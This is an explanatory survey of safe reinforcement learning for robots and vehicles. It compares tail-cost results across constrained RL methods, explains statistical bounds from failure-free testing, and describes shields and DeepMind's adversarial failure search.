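| Quantile critic | A network predicts 32 quantiles of the cost to come for each state and action, and the agent pays for the highest ones. | 9 |

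The quantile critic should be the most selective of these methods, because it can assign the same action a high cost at the edge of a hazard and a low cost on open floor. The tail-driven multiplier relies on very little data. One version uses CVaR at 0.1, which for ten episodes is the cost of the worst one.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, the return fell towards zero, while the CVaR on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the CVaR stayed between 200 and 420 while the return was almost zero. The multiplier-based methods kept a high return only when the penalty weight was near zero, and their mean costs were then far over budget.

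Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards lie where the robot needs to go, so a penalty on hazards also discourages the task, though they note that the experiment does not isolate the cause. This could explain the lost return but not the tail of high-cost episodes. The hazards in PointGoal1 don't move, so a robot that stayed still on clear floor would earn no return and incur no cost, even in its worst episodes. The tightened methods lost the return but did not learn this policy.

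The robots they produced reached few goals and still spent more than a hundred steps inside hazards in their worst episodes. In a related test of OQ-SAC, the highest-cost navigation episodes accumulated cost over long stretches. This looks more like a robot that drives into a hazard and hasn't learned to leave than one that takes calculated shortcuts, which would make the problem at least partly a failure of learning.

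### Better results with speed limits

The same study also covered four of Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks, where agents incur cost by running too fast. Several methods were tail-safe on these tasks, including OQ-SAC (optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC), which adapts ORAC from *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

OQ-SAC trains three networks to predict reward and three to predict cost. Each cost network predicts 16 quantiles, and the agent pays for the average of the highest four. While collecting data, the agent uses deliberately hopeful estimates,

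$$\hat Q^R = \bar q + 2 s_q, \qquad \hat Q^C = \bar c - s_c,$$

where $\bar q$ and $\bar c$ are the average predictions of reward and tail cost, and $s_q$ and $s_c$ measure how much the networks disagree. It shifts each action slightly in the direction that these estimates favour. The agent therefore tries actions whose consequences are uncertain, which a cautious learner might never test.

The next table gives the return and then the CVaR at 0.1. Bold marks methods that were tail-safe in every training run.

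| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | **2868, 0** | 3255, 597 | 3146, 581 | **2756, 0** |
| Hopper (one leg) | **877, 1.0** | 1164, 97 | 517, 18 | 1016, 180 |
| Ant | **2656, 0.9** | **2909, 6.1** | 171, 15 | **−683, 4.5** |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 1617, 10.7 | **1273, 6.8** | 551, 54 | 481, 34 |

OQ-SAC missed the standard on Walker2d because one of its five runs had a CVaR of 28.3. Its safety doesn't seem to come from its special features. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, a version that penalised the mean predicted cost and a version without optimistic exploration were both tail-safe in every run. On Hopper, they also earned more reward than the full method, at 1246 and 1162 respectively.

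Even the standard algorithms could be tail-safe when trained with a stricter cost budget. When Tetteh and Fleming trained PPO-Lagrangian on Hopper with a budget of 5 instead of 25, it earned a return of 1319 with a CVaR of zero. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on HalfCheetah with a training budget of 10 and on Hopper with a budget of 5. These are single runs, but they suggest that on some tasks a designer can control the tail by setting a lower target for average cost.

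On four navigation tasks, by contrast, OQ-SAC, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian all failed, with CVaRs from 76 to 475 and no mean return above 8.

### Safe episodes that also earn reward

Tetteh and Fleming attribute the contrast to how often an episode is both safe and high in return. In a test of 200 episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, with median returns above 2,900 in those episodes. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes earned almost no return. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and high in return.

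This fits the results, but it nearly restates them. A tail-safe policy must stay within budget in at least nine episodes out of ten, so one with a high return will almost inevitably have frequent safe episodes with high returns. The researchers call the pattern an association, not a necessary or sufficient condition. It would be more informative if someone could measure it early in training and use it to predict which tasks will turn out well.

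A simpler explanation may be that a running robot can always slow down, while a navigating robot gets a new layout every episode, a difference already seen in Safety-Gymnasium's results. If so, a running policy that is safe in one episode is likely to be safe in the rest.

Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1 to see how it matters, training OQ-SAC once on each version.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Return in those episodes | Worst tenth |
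|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

As the number of hazards rises from one to four to eight, the return hardly changes but the tail of the cost distribution gets steadily worse. The agent trained with two hazards evidently failed to learn the task. Its results also show that a high share of safe episodes can coexist with high costs in the rest, since its six unsafe episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177.

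The run with a single hazard is the most puzzling. A robot can surely drive around one painted circle without losing much reward, yet this one exceeded the budget of 25 in ten episodes out of a hundred. The likely reason is that OQ-SAC trains with a fixed penalty weight, here 0.06, and doesn't use the budget, so the weight doesn't rise when the agent exceeds it. The test therefore shows how the tail grows with the number of hazards at one penalty weight, but not whether a higher weight would have controlled it. Running several penalty weights with one hazard would be an easy way to find out.

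### Methods, training time or layouts

Most of the results come from three training runs, some from only one or two, and each run's tail estimate uses ten episodes. That is little evidence for judging a result as close to the budget as OQ-SAC's 28.3 on Walker2d. The small sample matters less for the main finding, because the smallest CVaR in the first table is 110, more than four times the budget.

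A larger difficulty is that the tail was controllable in all the running tasks and none of the navigation tasks. The two groups differ in rewards, robots and the source of costs, so the study can't show which difference matters. Training was also short, at one million steps, or about a thousand full-length episodes. Tomilin and colleagues trained for 500 million steps on CRAX.

Some evidence suggests that longer training helps. Tomilin and colleagues trained SAC-Lagrangian on the easiest CRAX Goal task and got a mean cost of 5.4, so its CVaR at 0.1 was at most 54. After one million steps on PointGoal1, the same algorithm had a CVaR of 116. The comparison is loose, because CRAX has more hazards but assigns a lower cost for grazing the edge of one. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15 and 35, and it adapted to both. The tighter budget reduced the return by more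 than the looser one raised it, but the agent could still do the tasks. They published no tail figures for either experiment.

Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *SteinGate*. They trained agents on PointGoal1 itself for ten million steps, with six runs per method. The table covers the last fifth of training.

| Method | Episodes within budget | Return in those episodes |
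|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.8% | 19.2 |
| Sauté | 56.3% | 14.3 |
| Simmer (Sauté with a budget that changes during training) | 85.8% | 12.3 |
| EVO (fits a statistical model to extreme costs) | 98.8% | 3.7 |
| SteinGate | 98.7% | 9.8 |

SteinGate's return of 9.8 is well below the 25 reached by agents that exceed the cost limit, but it hasn't collapsed. Whether these policies were tail-safe depends on how high the costs were in the 1.3% of episodes that were unsafe. If the other episodes in the worst tenth cost 10 each, the unsafe ones could average up to about 125 before the CVaR exceeded 25.

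The layouts of PointGoal1 therefore probably don't make rare, high-cost episodes unavoidable. More training isn't enough to prevent such episodes. After one million steps, CPO had a mean cost of 19 and a return of 2.9. In the ten-million-step experiment, its return was much higher, but it exceeded the cost budget in three-quarters of episodes. As the agent became more capable, it apparently reached more goals by driving through more hazards.

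Poor exploration can also leave an agent with a bad tail. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a small maze with a guard, in which the risk-averse choice is a long path. With the guard's probability set to 0.15, WCSAC settled on the long path in 60% of its ten runs and ORAC in all of them. At 0.1, the figures were 30% and 80%. WCSAC is designed to control the tail, but it often failed to find the safe policy that was available. However, OQ-SAC explores in a similar way to ORAC and failed on all four navigation tasks, so poor exploration is at most part of the explanation there.

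Tetteh and Fleming reset the test episodes with the same 100 random seeds for every policy, so the worst episodes could be compared across algorithms without new training. If the same layouts led to high costs for every algorithm, the layouts would be a large part of the cause. If each algorithm had high costs on different layouts, the methods or their training would be the more likely cause.

### Other ways to measure severity

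CVaR summarises total episode cost, so it misses some important differences. The next table compares four invented robots. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and every unsafe step costs 1.

| Behaviour | Mean cost | Worst tenth | Longest unbroken violation | Episodes over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one episode in ten, 100 unsafe steps in a row | 10 | 100 | 10% of the episode | 10% |
| In one episode in ten, 100 separate unsafe steps | 10 | 100 | 0.1% | 10% |
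| In one episode in ten, 200 unsafe steps in a row | 20 | 200 | 20% | 10% |
| In every episode, 24 separate unsafe steps | 24 | 24 | 0.1% | 0% |

The mean and the CVaR are the same for the first two robots. If the hazard is a hot surface, though, a hundred steps in a row may destroy the robot, while a hundred brief touches may do no damage. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure that separates them, the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC):

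$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_D\left[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}\right].$$

Here $D$ is a batch of training episodes, $d_\tau^{\max}$ is the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in episode $\tau$, and $l_\tau$ is the episode's length. They calculate this measure separately for each third of training and average over the batches with the highest values. Dividing by the length keeps a robot from looking safe merely because it falls over early and ends the episode.

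They tested it in Circle2D, a small world where the agent gets more reward the closer it is to the centre of a forbidden circle. On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC both spent 11% of their training steps in violation, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, which corresponds to violations lasting half an episode. The order reversed after training, when WCSAC's policy had a mean cost of 0.01 and CPO's had 8.28, against a limit of 5. EMCC in this form measures harm during training and can be a poor guide to the finished policy. A benchmark could calculate it on test episodes instead.

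Some of the EMCC comparisons are also uneven, because CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch while the SAC-based methods collected only one, and the largest of 20 values tends to be higher than a single value. Eckel and colleagues judge TRPO-Lagrangian's exploration on a Safety-Gymnasium Circle task more dangerous than SAC-Lagrangian's partly from such a comparison, although SAC-Lagrangian spent about twice as large a share of its training steps in violation. EMCC is also unsuitable for collisions, since a fatal crash that takes one step scores about as low as briefly touching the edge of a hazard.

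SteinGate can flag the robot in the last row, which passes every limit on mean or tail cost but never has much room to spare. Chemingui and colleagues first scale each episode's cost $C$ by the budget $d$ and cap it,

$$\tilde C = \min\{C/d,\; 1\}.$$

They then compare recent training episodes with a *safe reference distribution*. The designer sets in advance what share of episodes should have zero cost, what share may exceed the budget, and how the costs in between should be spread. By default, these in-between costs average about 7 for a budget of 25. The algorithm uses the kernelized Stein discrepancy to measure how far the observed costs in this middle range depart from the reference, then adds penalties for too many episodes over budget and too few with zero cost. If the total is too high, the next update ignores reward and only reduces cost.

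Costs that crowd just below the limit can therefore trigger a correction before any episode exceeds it. The drawback of the cap is that costs of 26 and 1,000 both become 1. SteinGate treats the first three robots in the table alike, even though the third has twice the cost of the others in its bad episodes. Chemingui and colleagues defend this by arguing that whether an agent exceeds its budget matters more than by how much. That is reasonable for a legal limit, but less so for radiation exposure, where the harm grows with the dose.

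Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, changed the costs themselves in order to make tails easier to study. They replaced the usual cost signals with

$$c(s,a) = c_a\|a\|^2 + c_b\,\mathbb{1}\{\|o(s)\| > 15\},$$

a small charge for large actions plus an occasional spike when the agent's observation $o(s)$ is large. On the Goal task a spike costs 10 and the limit is 0.65 per step, so an episode of 1,000 steps has to contain about 65 spikes to exceed it. The spikes don't represent any physical hazard, and the researchers describe them as a stress test.

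They trained seven methods on five tasks, with five runs each. Of the 175 final policies, 18 met the limit on mean cost but exceeded it on CVaR. This gives some indication of how often mean cost hides bad episodes, though only for this artificial cost. Their CVaR covers the worst 5% of 20 test episodes, which is one episode, so each policy's CVaR is its largest observed cost. A policy that fails badly in one episode out of fifty would complete all 20 test episodes without a failure about two-thirds of the time.

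Hou and colleagues' method, BCPPO, tries to anticipate dangers the agent has rarely encountered. It trains five networks to predict future cost and penalises actions on which they disagree. When the researchers removed one region of the training data, disagreement identified that region better than it did in control runs that lost the same amount of data. CVaR, EMCC and SteinGate's comparison depend on costs that have already occurred, so they can't give this kind of warning. However, disagreement misses hazards that are random but familiar, because all five networks may correctly predict the same average cost.

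On average, no other method tested had both a higher return and a lower CVaR than BCPPO on any task. But BCPPO multiplies the disagreement penalty by the same weight that controls mean cost. When mean cost stays below the limit, that weight can fall to zero and the penalty disappears. On the Ant task, the weight was above zero in only 0.1% of recorded updates. BCPPO may therefore fail to correct a policy that has a low mean cost but a few terrible episodes.

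## How much a finite test can show, and what a proof adds

A policy that fails in one episode out of fifty has a 13% chance of completing 100 test episodes without a failure. A clean record therefore can't show that a policy never fails, but it does put an upper bound on how often the policy could plausibly fail.

### A test without failures

The *failure probability* $p$ is the chance that an episode drawn from the test distribution contains a failure. The tester decides beforehand what counts as one, such as any contact with a person or an episode cost above 25. If episodes are independent, the policy completes $n$ of them without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

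$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) describes it as very accurate for large $n$.

| Failure-free episodes | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
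| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 128 | 2.31% | 2.34% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |

Tetteh and Fleming tested most policies for 100 episodes, and the CRAX evaluation used 128. A policy that never failed in one of these tests could still fail in 2% to 3% of episodes.

A million episodes of 1,000 steps is a billion steps, twice what Tomilin and colleagues used to train each CRAX agent. That is practical on a fast simulator, but a physical robot that needs a minute per episode would take almost two years. The bound of three in a million might still not be enough, because a fleet of 1,000 robots, each running 100 episodes a day, could have about 110 failures a year.

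The bound also assumes that the tester didn't pick the policy because it passed. Suppose a developer has 20 policies, each with a 3% chance of failing in an episode, and tests each for 100 episodes. On average, about one of them will pass every episode by luck. If the developer picks that one for release, its record isn't evidence that it is better than the others, and it needs a new test.

If the policy fails once during the test, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and with two failures it is about $6.3/n$. Requiring zero failures can reject good policies. Showing that $p$ is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failure-free episodes, but a policy that fails in 0.05% of episodes, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through them without a failure. A longer test that allows a few failures would be more likely to pass this policy.

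### One failure in 100 million miles

If the target is one failure in 100 million miles, the rule of three requires 300 million miles without a failure. *Driving to safety*, by Kalra and Paddock (2016) at the US research organisation RAND, made this kind of calculation for self-driving cars. It compared them with human drivers in the United States, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The last column of the table assumes 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

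| What the test should establish, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 5 billion | 225 years |
| The death rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 years |

The last row is so large because estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about $(1.96/0.2)^2 = 96$ deaths. The second row is optimistic, since a test of that length would have only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. At the time, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test driving alone to demonstrate safety with respect to deaths before releasing the cars.

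Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost the 275 million in the first row, but the company still considers it too few for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. It has enough miles to compare more common outcomes, and reports about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Most of this evidence could only come from cars already in service, so the company did not have it when it first had to decide whether to release them.

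A short test is much better at showing that a bad policy is unsafe than at showing that a good one is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. They found a crash rate of 0.00301 per mile, about 1,000 times that of an average human driver. At that rate, the chance of at least one crash in 1,000 miles is 95%. Adversarial evaluation, which searches for situations where the agent fails, can need even fewer episodes.

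### What the bound assumes

Episodes aren't independent when they share a cause of failure. Suppose a tester runs a deterministic policy in a deterministic simulator, ten times in each of ten room layouts. The ten runs in each layout are identical, so 100 clean episodes provide only as much evidence as ten, and the bound rises from 3% to 26%. Counting steps instead of episodes has a similar problem. A robot that avoids the hazards for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps hasn't passed 100,000 independent tests, because its position at one step largely determines its position at the next.

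The policy also has to stay the same. An update produces a new policy, so strictly the count starts again from zero. Waymo pools crashes from all its software releases because dividing the miles among them would leave too little data for each. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the effect of the service so far, but a dangerous fault in a new release could have little effect on results pooled over 271 million miles. Waymo uses separate checks to decide whether each release is ready. Even a change in how the agent selects actions matters. Tetteh and Fleming tested policies that always took their mean action, so their results wouldn't necessarily hold if the same networks sampled actions at random.

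If conditions in use differ from those in the test, the bound can be wrong by any amount. Suppose a robot completes a million episodes on dry floors without a failure, then moves to a building where the floor is wet in 1% of episodes. If it always fails on wet floors, its failure probability is at least 1%, more than 3,000 times the bound. Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets in cities without appreciable snow, so it doesn't show how the cars would perform in a snowstorm or on a freeway. Certificates built from field data are meant to account for such differences.

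The test must also detect failures when they occur. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, advises reviewers who find no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same caution applies to cost functions. A million zero-cost episodes in Safety Gym's level 1 Goal task would place no upper limit on how often the agent breaks vases, because the task's cost function does not count broken vases.

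### Many episodes or many training runs

Testing one policy for a million episodes gives strong evidence about that policy but very little about the algorithm that produced it. If a researcher trains ten policies and all pass, that is only ten trials of the algorithm. The exact formula with $n = 10$ gives a bound of 26%, so the algorithm could still produce an unacceptable policy in about a quarter of training runs. With three runs, as in the original Safety Gym experiments, the bound is 63%. The 20 runs in CRAX's analysis of training variation would give 14%, and getting the bound below 5% would take 59 runs with no failures.

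A company that plans to install one finished policy on all its robots should test that policy for as many episodes as it can. If it retrains the agent for every customer, it also needs to know how much the failure probability varies between training runs. An average over episodes and training runs can hide this variation. For example, if nine policies never fail and the tenth fails in one episode out of ten, the mean failure probability is 1%, a tenth of the failure probability of the worst policy.

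### Statistical model checking

When failures are common enough to observe, a tester can estimate their probability directly. *Statistical model checking* does this by running many simulated episodes, with a stated error and confidence. A Markov decision process leaves the choice of action open, but a fixed policy settles it, so only chance remains and the tester can count how often each outcome occurs. *Deep statistical model checking* applies the method to policies that are neural networks. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, require

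$$\mathbb{P}\left[\,|\hat p - p| > \varepsilon\,\right] < \kappa,$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimated probability. They set the error $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 and $\kappa$ to 0.05 for their final evaluations.

By Hoeffding's inequality, $n = \ln(2/\kappa)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ episodes are always enough, which is 18,445 for these settings. An error of 0.01 is fine for a policy that fails a quarter of the time, but far too large for rare failures. Estimating $p$ to within one in a million would take 1.8 trillion episodes by the same formula, while three million episodes without a failure are enough to bound $p$ below one in a million.

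Gros and colleagues also run these evaluations during training and use the results to decide where the agent needs practice. Their framework, RARE, keeps an archive of states the agent has visited. It favours states that are unfamiliar or where the network's predictions are inconsistent from one step to the next. At regular intervals it runs the current policy $\pi$ from every archived state and every normal starting state, and estimates its chance of reaching the goal, $E_\pi(s)$. It then calculates an approximate *regret*,

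$$\hat R(s) = E_{\text{best}}(s) - E_\pi(s),$$

where $E_{\text{best}}(s)$ is the best earlier result from a similar state. One version of RARE starts more training episodes in states with high regret. The other version gives experience from those episodes more weight when it updates the network.

Regret is more useful here than the failure probability alone. A state where the agent succeeds 60% of the time, and has never done better, may just be difficult. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time in another state but once reached 95% nearby, more practice in that state would probably help. When Gros and colleagues removed the regret estimate, the agent spent too much time in a narrow passage where even the best policy would often fail.

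One test of RARE used Racetrack, where a car on a grid has to reach a finish line without hitting a wall. Each attempt to accelerate or brake fails with probability 0.25 or 0.50, depending on the map. On one map, ordinary deep Q-learning reached the goal with probability 0.50. Go-Explore, which restarts training from rarely visited states, reached it with probability 0.65, and RARE with probability 0.74. On the easier River map, RARE did about as well as the other methods. It did better than Go-Explore in a grid world with moving obstacles and a door, where deep Q-learning never found the goal.

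These results exclude training runs in which the agent never learned to reach the goal, so they overstate what a developer could expect from a single new run. Evaluation can also take many episodes. On the Maze map, RARE keeps 151 archived states and allows an error of 0.05 during training. By Hoeffding's formula, one round of evaluation would take about 111,000 episodes, more than the 100,000 in all of training, though other sampling rules can need fewer.

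In the bachelor's thesis *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*, Scherer (2025) adapted RARE to Safety-Gymnasium. RARE often improved the average chance of survival or reduced its variation on the Circle task, but the benefit depended on the robot, the task and the reward.

### How a shield uses a proof

Even in RARE's best Racetrack result, about a quarter of episodes didn't reach the goal. Measuring a failure probability accurately doesn't prevent the failures. A *shield* is meant to prevent them. For each state, it uses a model of the environment to calculate which actions keep the probability of a violation within a bound, and it blocks the rest.

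The method of Galesloot and colleagues builds the shield from recorded data. It first estimates the probability of each transition from the number of times it occurs in the data, and puts a margin around the estimate:

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}, \qquad \delta_T = \frac{\delta}{\text{number of possible transitions}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of times the data include that action in that state, and $\delta$ limits the chance that any of the intervals misses the true value. They use $\delta = 0.1$. The algorithm then calculates the chance of reaching the target safely, assuming the worst probabilities that the intervals allow:

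$$Q(s,a) = \min_{T} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a).$$

As before, $V$ is 1 in target states and 0 in unsafe ones. The designer chooses a risk limit $\theta$, and the shield allows an action only if $Q(s,a) > 1 - \theta$.

For example, a grid with 64 states, four actions per state and three possible outcomes per action has 768 transitions. One action has led into a hole in 5% of recorded attempts, and otherwise to a state from which the agent is certain to reach the target. With 100 recorded attempts, the margin is 22 percentage points, so the worst-case risk is 27% and a shield with $\theta = 0.2$ blocks the action. With 1,000 attempts at the same rate, the margin is 7 points and the worst-case risk is 12%, so the shield allows it.

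Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every action the shield allows meets the risk limit in the true environment. The proof requires that every state has at least one such action. If a state has none, their implementation allows the actions that come closest to meeting the limit.

This guarantee does not keep the agent's overall probability of failure below $\theta$, because it applies to each action separately and assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield does not account for risks the agent has already taken. Suppose the agent can repeatedly choose an action with a 10% chance of falling into a hole, and could stop at any time and walk safely to the target. With $\theta = 0.2$, the shield allows this action every time, but an agent that takes it ten times has a 65% chance of falling. Galesloot and colleagues call a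 policy "$\theta$-safe" if it uses only allowed actions, so a $\theta$-safe policy can have a failure probability above $\theta$.

### What the shields achieved

They tested shields on four problems. For Random MDPs, the paper gives two different sizes.

| Problem | Task | States | Risk limit $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | Act safely in a randomly generated environment | 50 or 100 | 0.2 |
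| Wet Chicken | Keep a boat near a waterfall without going over | 26 | 0.2 |
| Frozen Lake | Cross an 8-by-8 grid without falling into a hole | 64 | 0.2 |
| Pacman | Reach a goal while avoiding two randomly moving ghosts | about 118,000 | 0.01 |

The researchers added the shield to two existing algorithms that learn from recorded data. One of them, SPIBB, copies the policy that collected the data wherever observations are scarce. Copying it is dangerous if that policy was unsafe, so the shielded version first removes the actions that the shield blocks.

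For each experiment they collected a dataset, trained a policy and calculated its expected return, repeating this 1,000 times. They reported the average return over all 1,000 policies and over the ten worst. The second figure is a CVaR over training runs, so it shows how bad the result can be with an unlucky dataset, rather than in an unlucky episode as in Tetteh and Fleming's study.

With small datasets, shielded methods generally did better than unshielded ones, and the gap was larger among the worst policies. In Pacman, the ten worst shielded policies had a higher average return than the full set of unshielded policies at every dataset size. With large datasets, the two kinds of method tended to reach similar returns, so the shield did little to limit performance.

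The evidence on safety itself is less direct. In all four problems, the unsafe states are the only ones with negative rewards, so a negative expected return means the policy sometimes enters one. Shielded policies on Frozen Lake almost never had a negative return. But a positive return doesn't rule out failures, because rewards for reaching the goal can outweigh the penalties. Each policy's failure probability would have been better evidence, and it should be easy to calculate on problems this small.

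### Limits of size and of the model

The number of states grows very quickly as agents or measurements are added. Pacman's maze has 49 cells, and an agent and two ghosts can occupy them in $49^3$ ways, or about 118,000. A third ghost would bring the total to 5.8 million and a fourth to 282 million. A robot with 20 continuous measurements, each divided into only ten levels, would have $10^{20}$ states. Statistical model checking scales better because it simulates only the states that the policy visits. The grid world with the door in the RARE experiments has about 30 billion states.

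The proof also depends on what the designers put into the model. Galesloot and colleagues assume they know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, and learn only their probabilities from data. If the ice on a real lake can crack where the model has no transition to a hole, the shield gives that danger a probability of zero. More recordings would narrow the other intervals but would not correct this mistake.

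### Why a proof still needs a benchmark

Within the model, there is a good case that a proof covering every possible episode makes a benchmark of a few hundred episodes unnecessary. Anyone who knows Frozen Lake's true probabilities can calculate a policy's failure probability exactly, while simulated episodes would only approximate it. A shield's guarantee also applies to any policy that uses only the allowed actions, so developers can retrain the agent without running a new set of test episodes.

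Tests can reveal problems that a proof misses because they lie outside its model, such as a missing transition, a programming error in the shield, or risk that builds up over many individually acceptable actions. Tests also show whether the agent is still useful. The Frozen Lake policies that never reached the goal were not. Scherer points out that a shield that operates during training can have a subtler drawback, because it may keep the agent away from risky states that it would learn from.

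Tests can check the model's assumptions as well as the agent. A single observed transition that the model treats as impossible invalidates the proof. If a million independent episodes in the real environment contain no such transition, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, that such transitions occur in fewer than about three episodes per million, provided the policy and the conditions stay the same.

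## Searching for the situations in which an agent fails

In random testing, most episodes cover situations that the agent handles well. If a simulated humanoid falls in one episode out of 110,000, a tester has to run 110,000 episodes on average to see one fall. *Adversarial evaluation* looks for the situations in which the agent is most likely to fail and concentrates the tests there. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) showed how to do this with a learned predictor of failure, and how to correct the result so that it still gives the agent's ordinary failure probability.

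### Finding one failure, or estimating how many there are

In *failure search*, the tester tries to find one starting situation from which the agent fails, using as few episodes as possible, so that engineers can study the failure and try to fix it. The search can succeed even if it finds the same weakness every time. In *risk estimation*, the tester estimates the failure probability $p$ over the ordinary range of starting situations, which requires covering every kind of failure that contributes much to $p$.

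For both tasks, the tester can choose the starting condition $x$, such as the shape of a racetrack or a robot's initial pose, but not the chance events that follow. The same start may therefore lead to a failure in one episode and not in the next. The chance of failure from a given start is

$$f_*(x) = \mathbb{P}[\text{failure} \mid \text{start } x].$$

If the tester knew $f_*$, the fastest search would run the agent repeatedly from the start with the highest value. In practice the tester has only a neural network $f$ that approximates $f_*$, and the start with the highest predicted value may be one where the network is wrong. Uesato and colleagues therefore draw a batch of random starts, run the agent from the one with the highest predicted value, and repeat with a new batch until the agent fails. Evaluating the network takes much less compute than running an episode, so they could screen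 1,000 racetracks or 10,000 poses for every episode they ran.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Running the finished agent many times and recording the outcomes is the obvious way to train $f$, but it yields very few examples of failure. The humanoid agent trained for about 300,000 episodes. At a rate of one fall in 110,000 episodes, a test of the same length would produce only about three failures.

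Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often, and the training run had already recorded when they did. Uesato and colleagues train the predictor on these records, a method they call a *continuation approach*. The network receives the episode's starting conditions, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, and predicts whether the episode will end in failure. Uesato and colleagues leave out records from the beginning of training, when the agent failed very often.

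They explain why this can work with a simple model. Suppose the failure probability is a product

$$f_*(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

where $g$ measures how hard the start is and $h$ how failure-prone the version $\theta$ is. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, it provides 1,000 times as many examples from which to learn $g$. The network may still get $h$ badly wrong for the final version, because that version hardly ever fails. That does no harm, since an error in $h$ changes every start's prediction by the same factor. It doesn't affect which starts look hardest, or how often the tester should sample one start relative to another.

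### Testing hard starts more often without biasing the estimate

To estimate risk, the tester draws a start from the ordinary distribution, accepts it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and otherwise draws again. The agent runs one episode from each accepted start. After $T$ episodes the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{Z}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{C_t}{\sqrt{f(x_t)}},$$

where $C_t$ is 1 if episode $t$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ is the average of $\sqrt{f}$ over ordinary starts. The tester can calculate $Z$ without running the agent. This technique, *importance sampling*, gives less weight to failures from starts that the test over-represents. The estimate is *unbiased*, which means that its average over many repeated tests equals $p$. This is true even if $f$ is inaccurate, as long as $f$ is above zero wherever the agent can fail.

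Suppose 99% of starts are easy, with a failure probability of one in a million, and 1% are hard, with a failure probability of one in a hundred.

| | Easy starts | Hard starts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary episodes | 99% | 1% |
| Failure probability $f$ | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| $\sqrt{f}$ | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Share of adversarial tests | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Weight of one failure | 1.99 | 0.0199 |

The overall failure probability is 0.000101, and nearly all of it comes from the hard starts. Estimating this probability with a standard error of 10% takes about 990,000 episodes with random testing and about 39,000 with the adversarial sampler, or 26 times fewer.

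Uesato and colleagues prove that sampling in proportion to the square root of $f$ gives the lowest possible variance when chance events affect the outcome. Sampling in proportion to $f$ itself would give the hard starts 99% of the tests, but the estimate would have exactly the same variance as in random testing. The easy starts would get so few tests that a single failure from one of them would have a weight of 101. If the start alone determines the outcome, $f$ is always 0 or 1 and the two rules are the same.

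### What DeepMind's tests found

One agent drove a car in the racing simulator TORCS, where hitting a wall counted as a failure. The other had to keep a simulated 21-joint humanoid standing, and failed if the humanoid's head dropped below 0.7 m. The table shows the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, as the median over five trained agents, with the range in brackets. The "replay" method reruns the starting conditions that led to failures during training.

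| Agent | Random testing | Replay | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | no gain | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 33 (19–56) |

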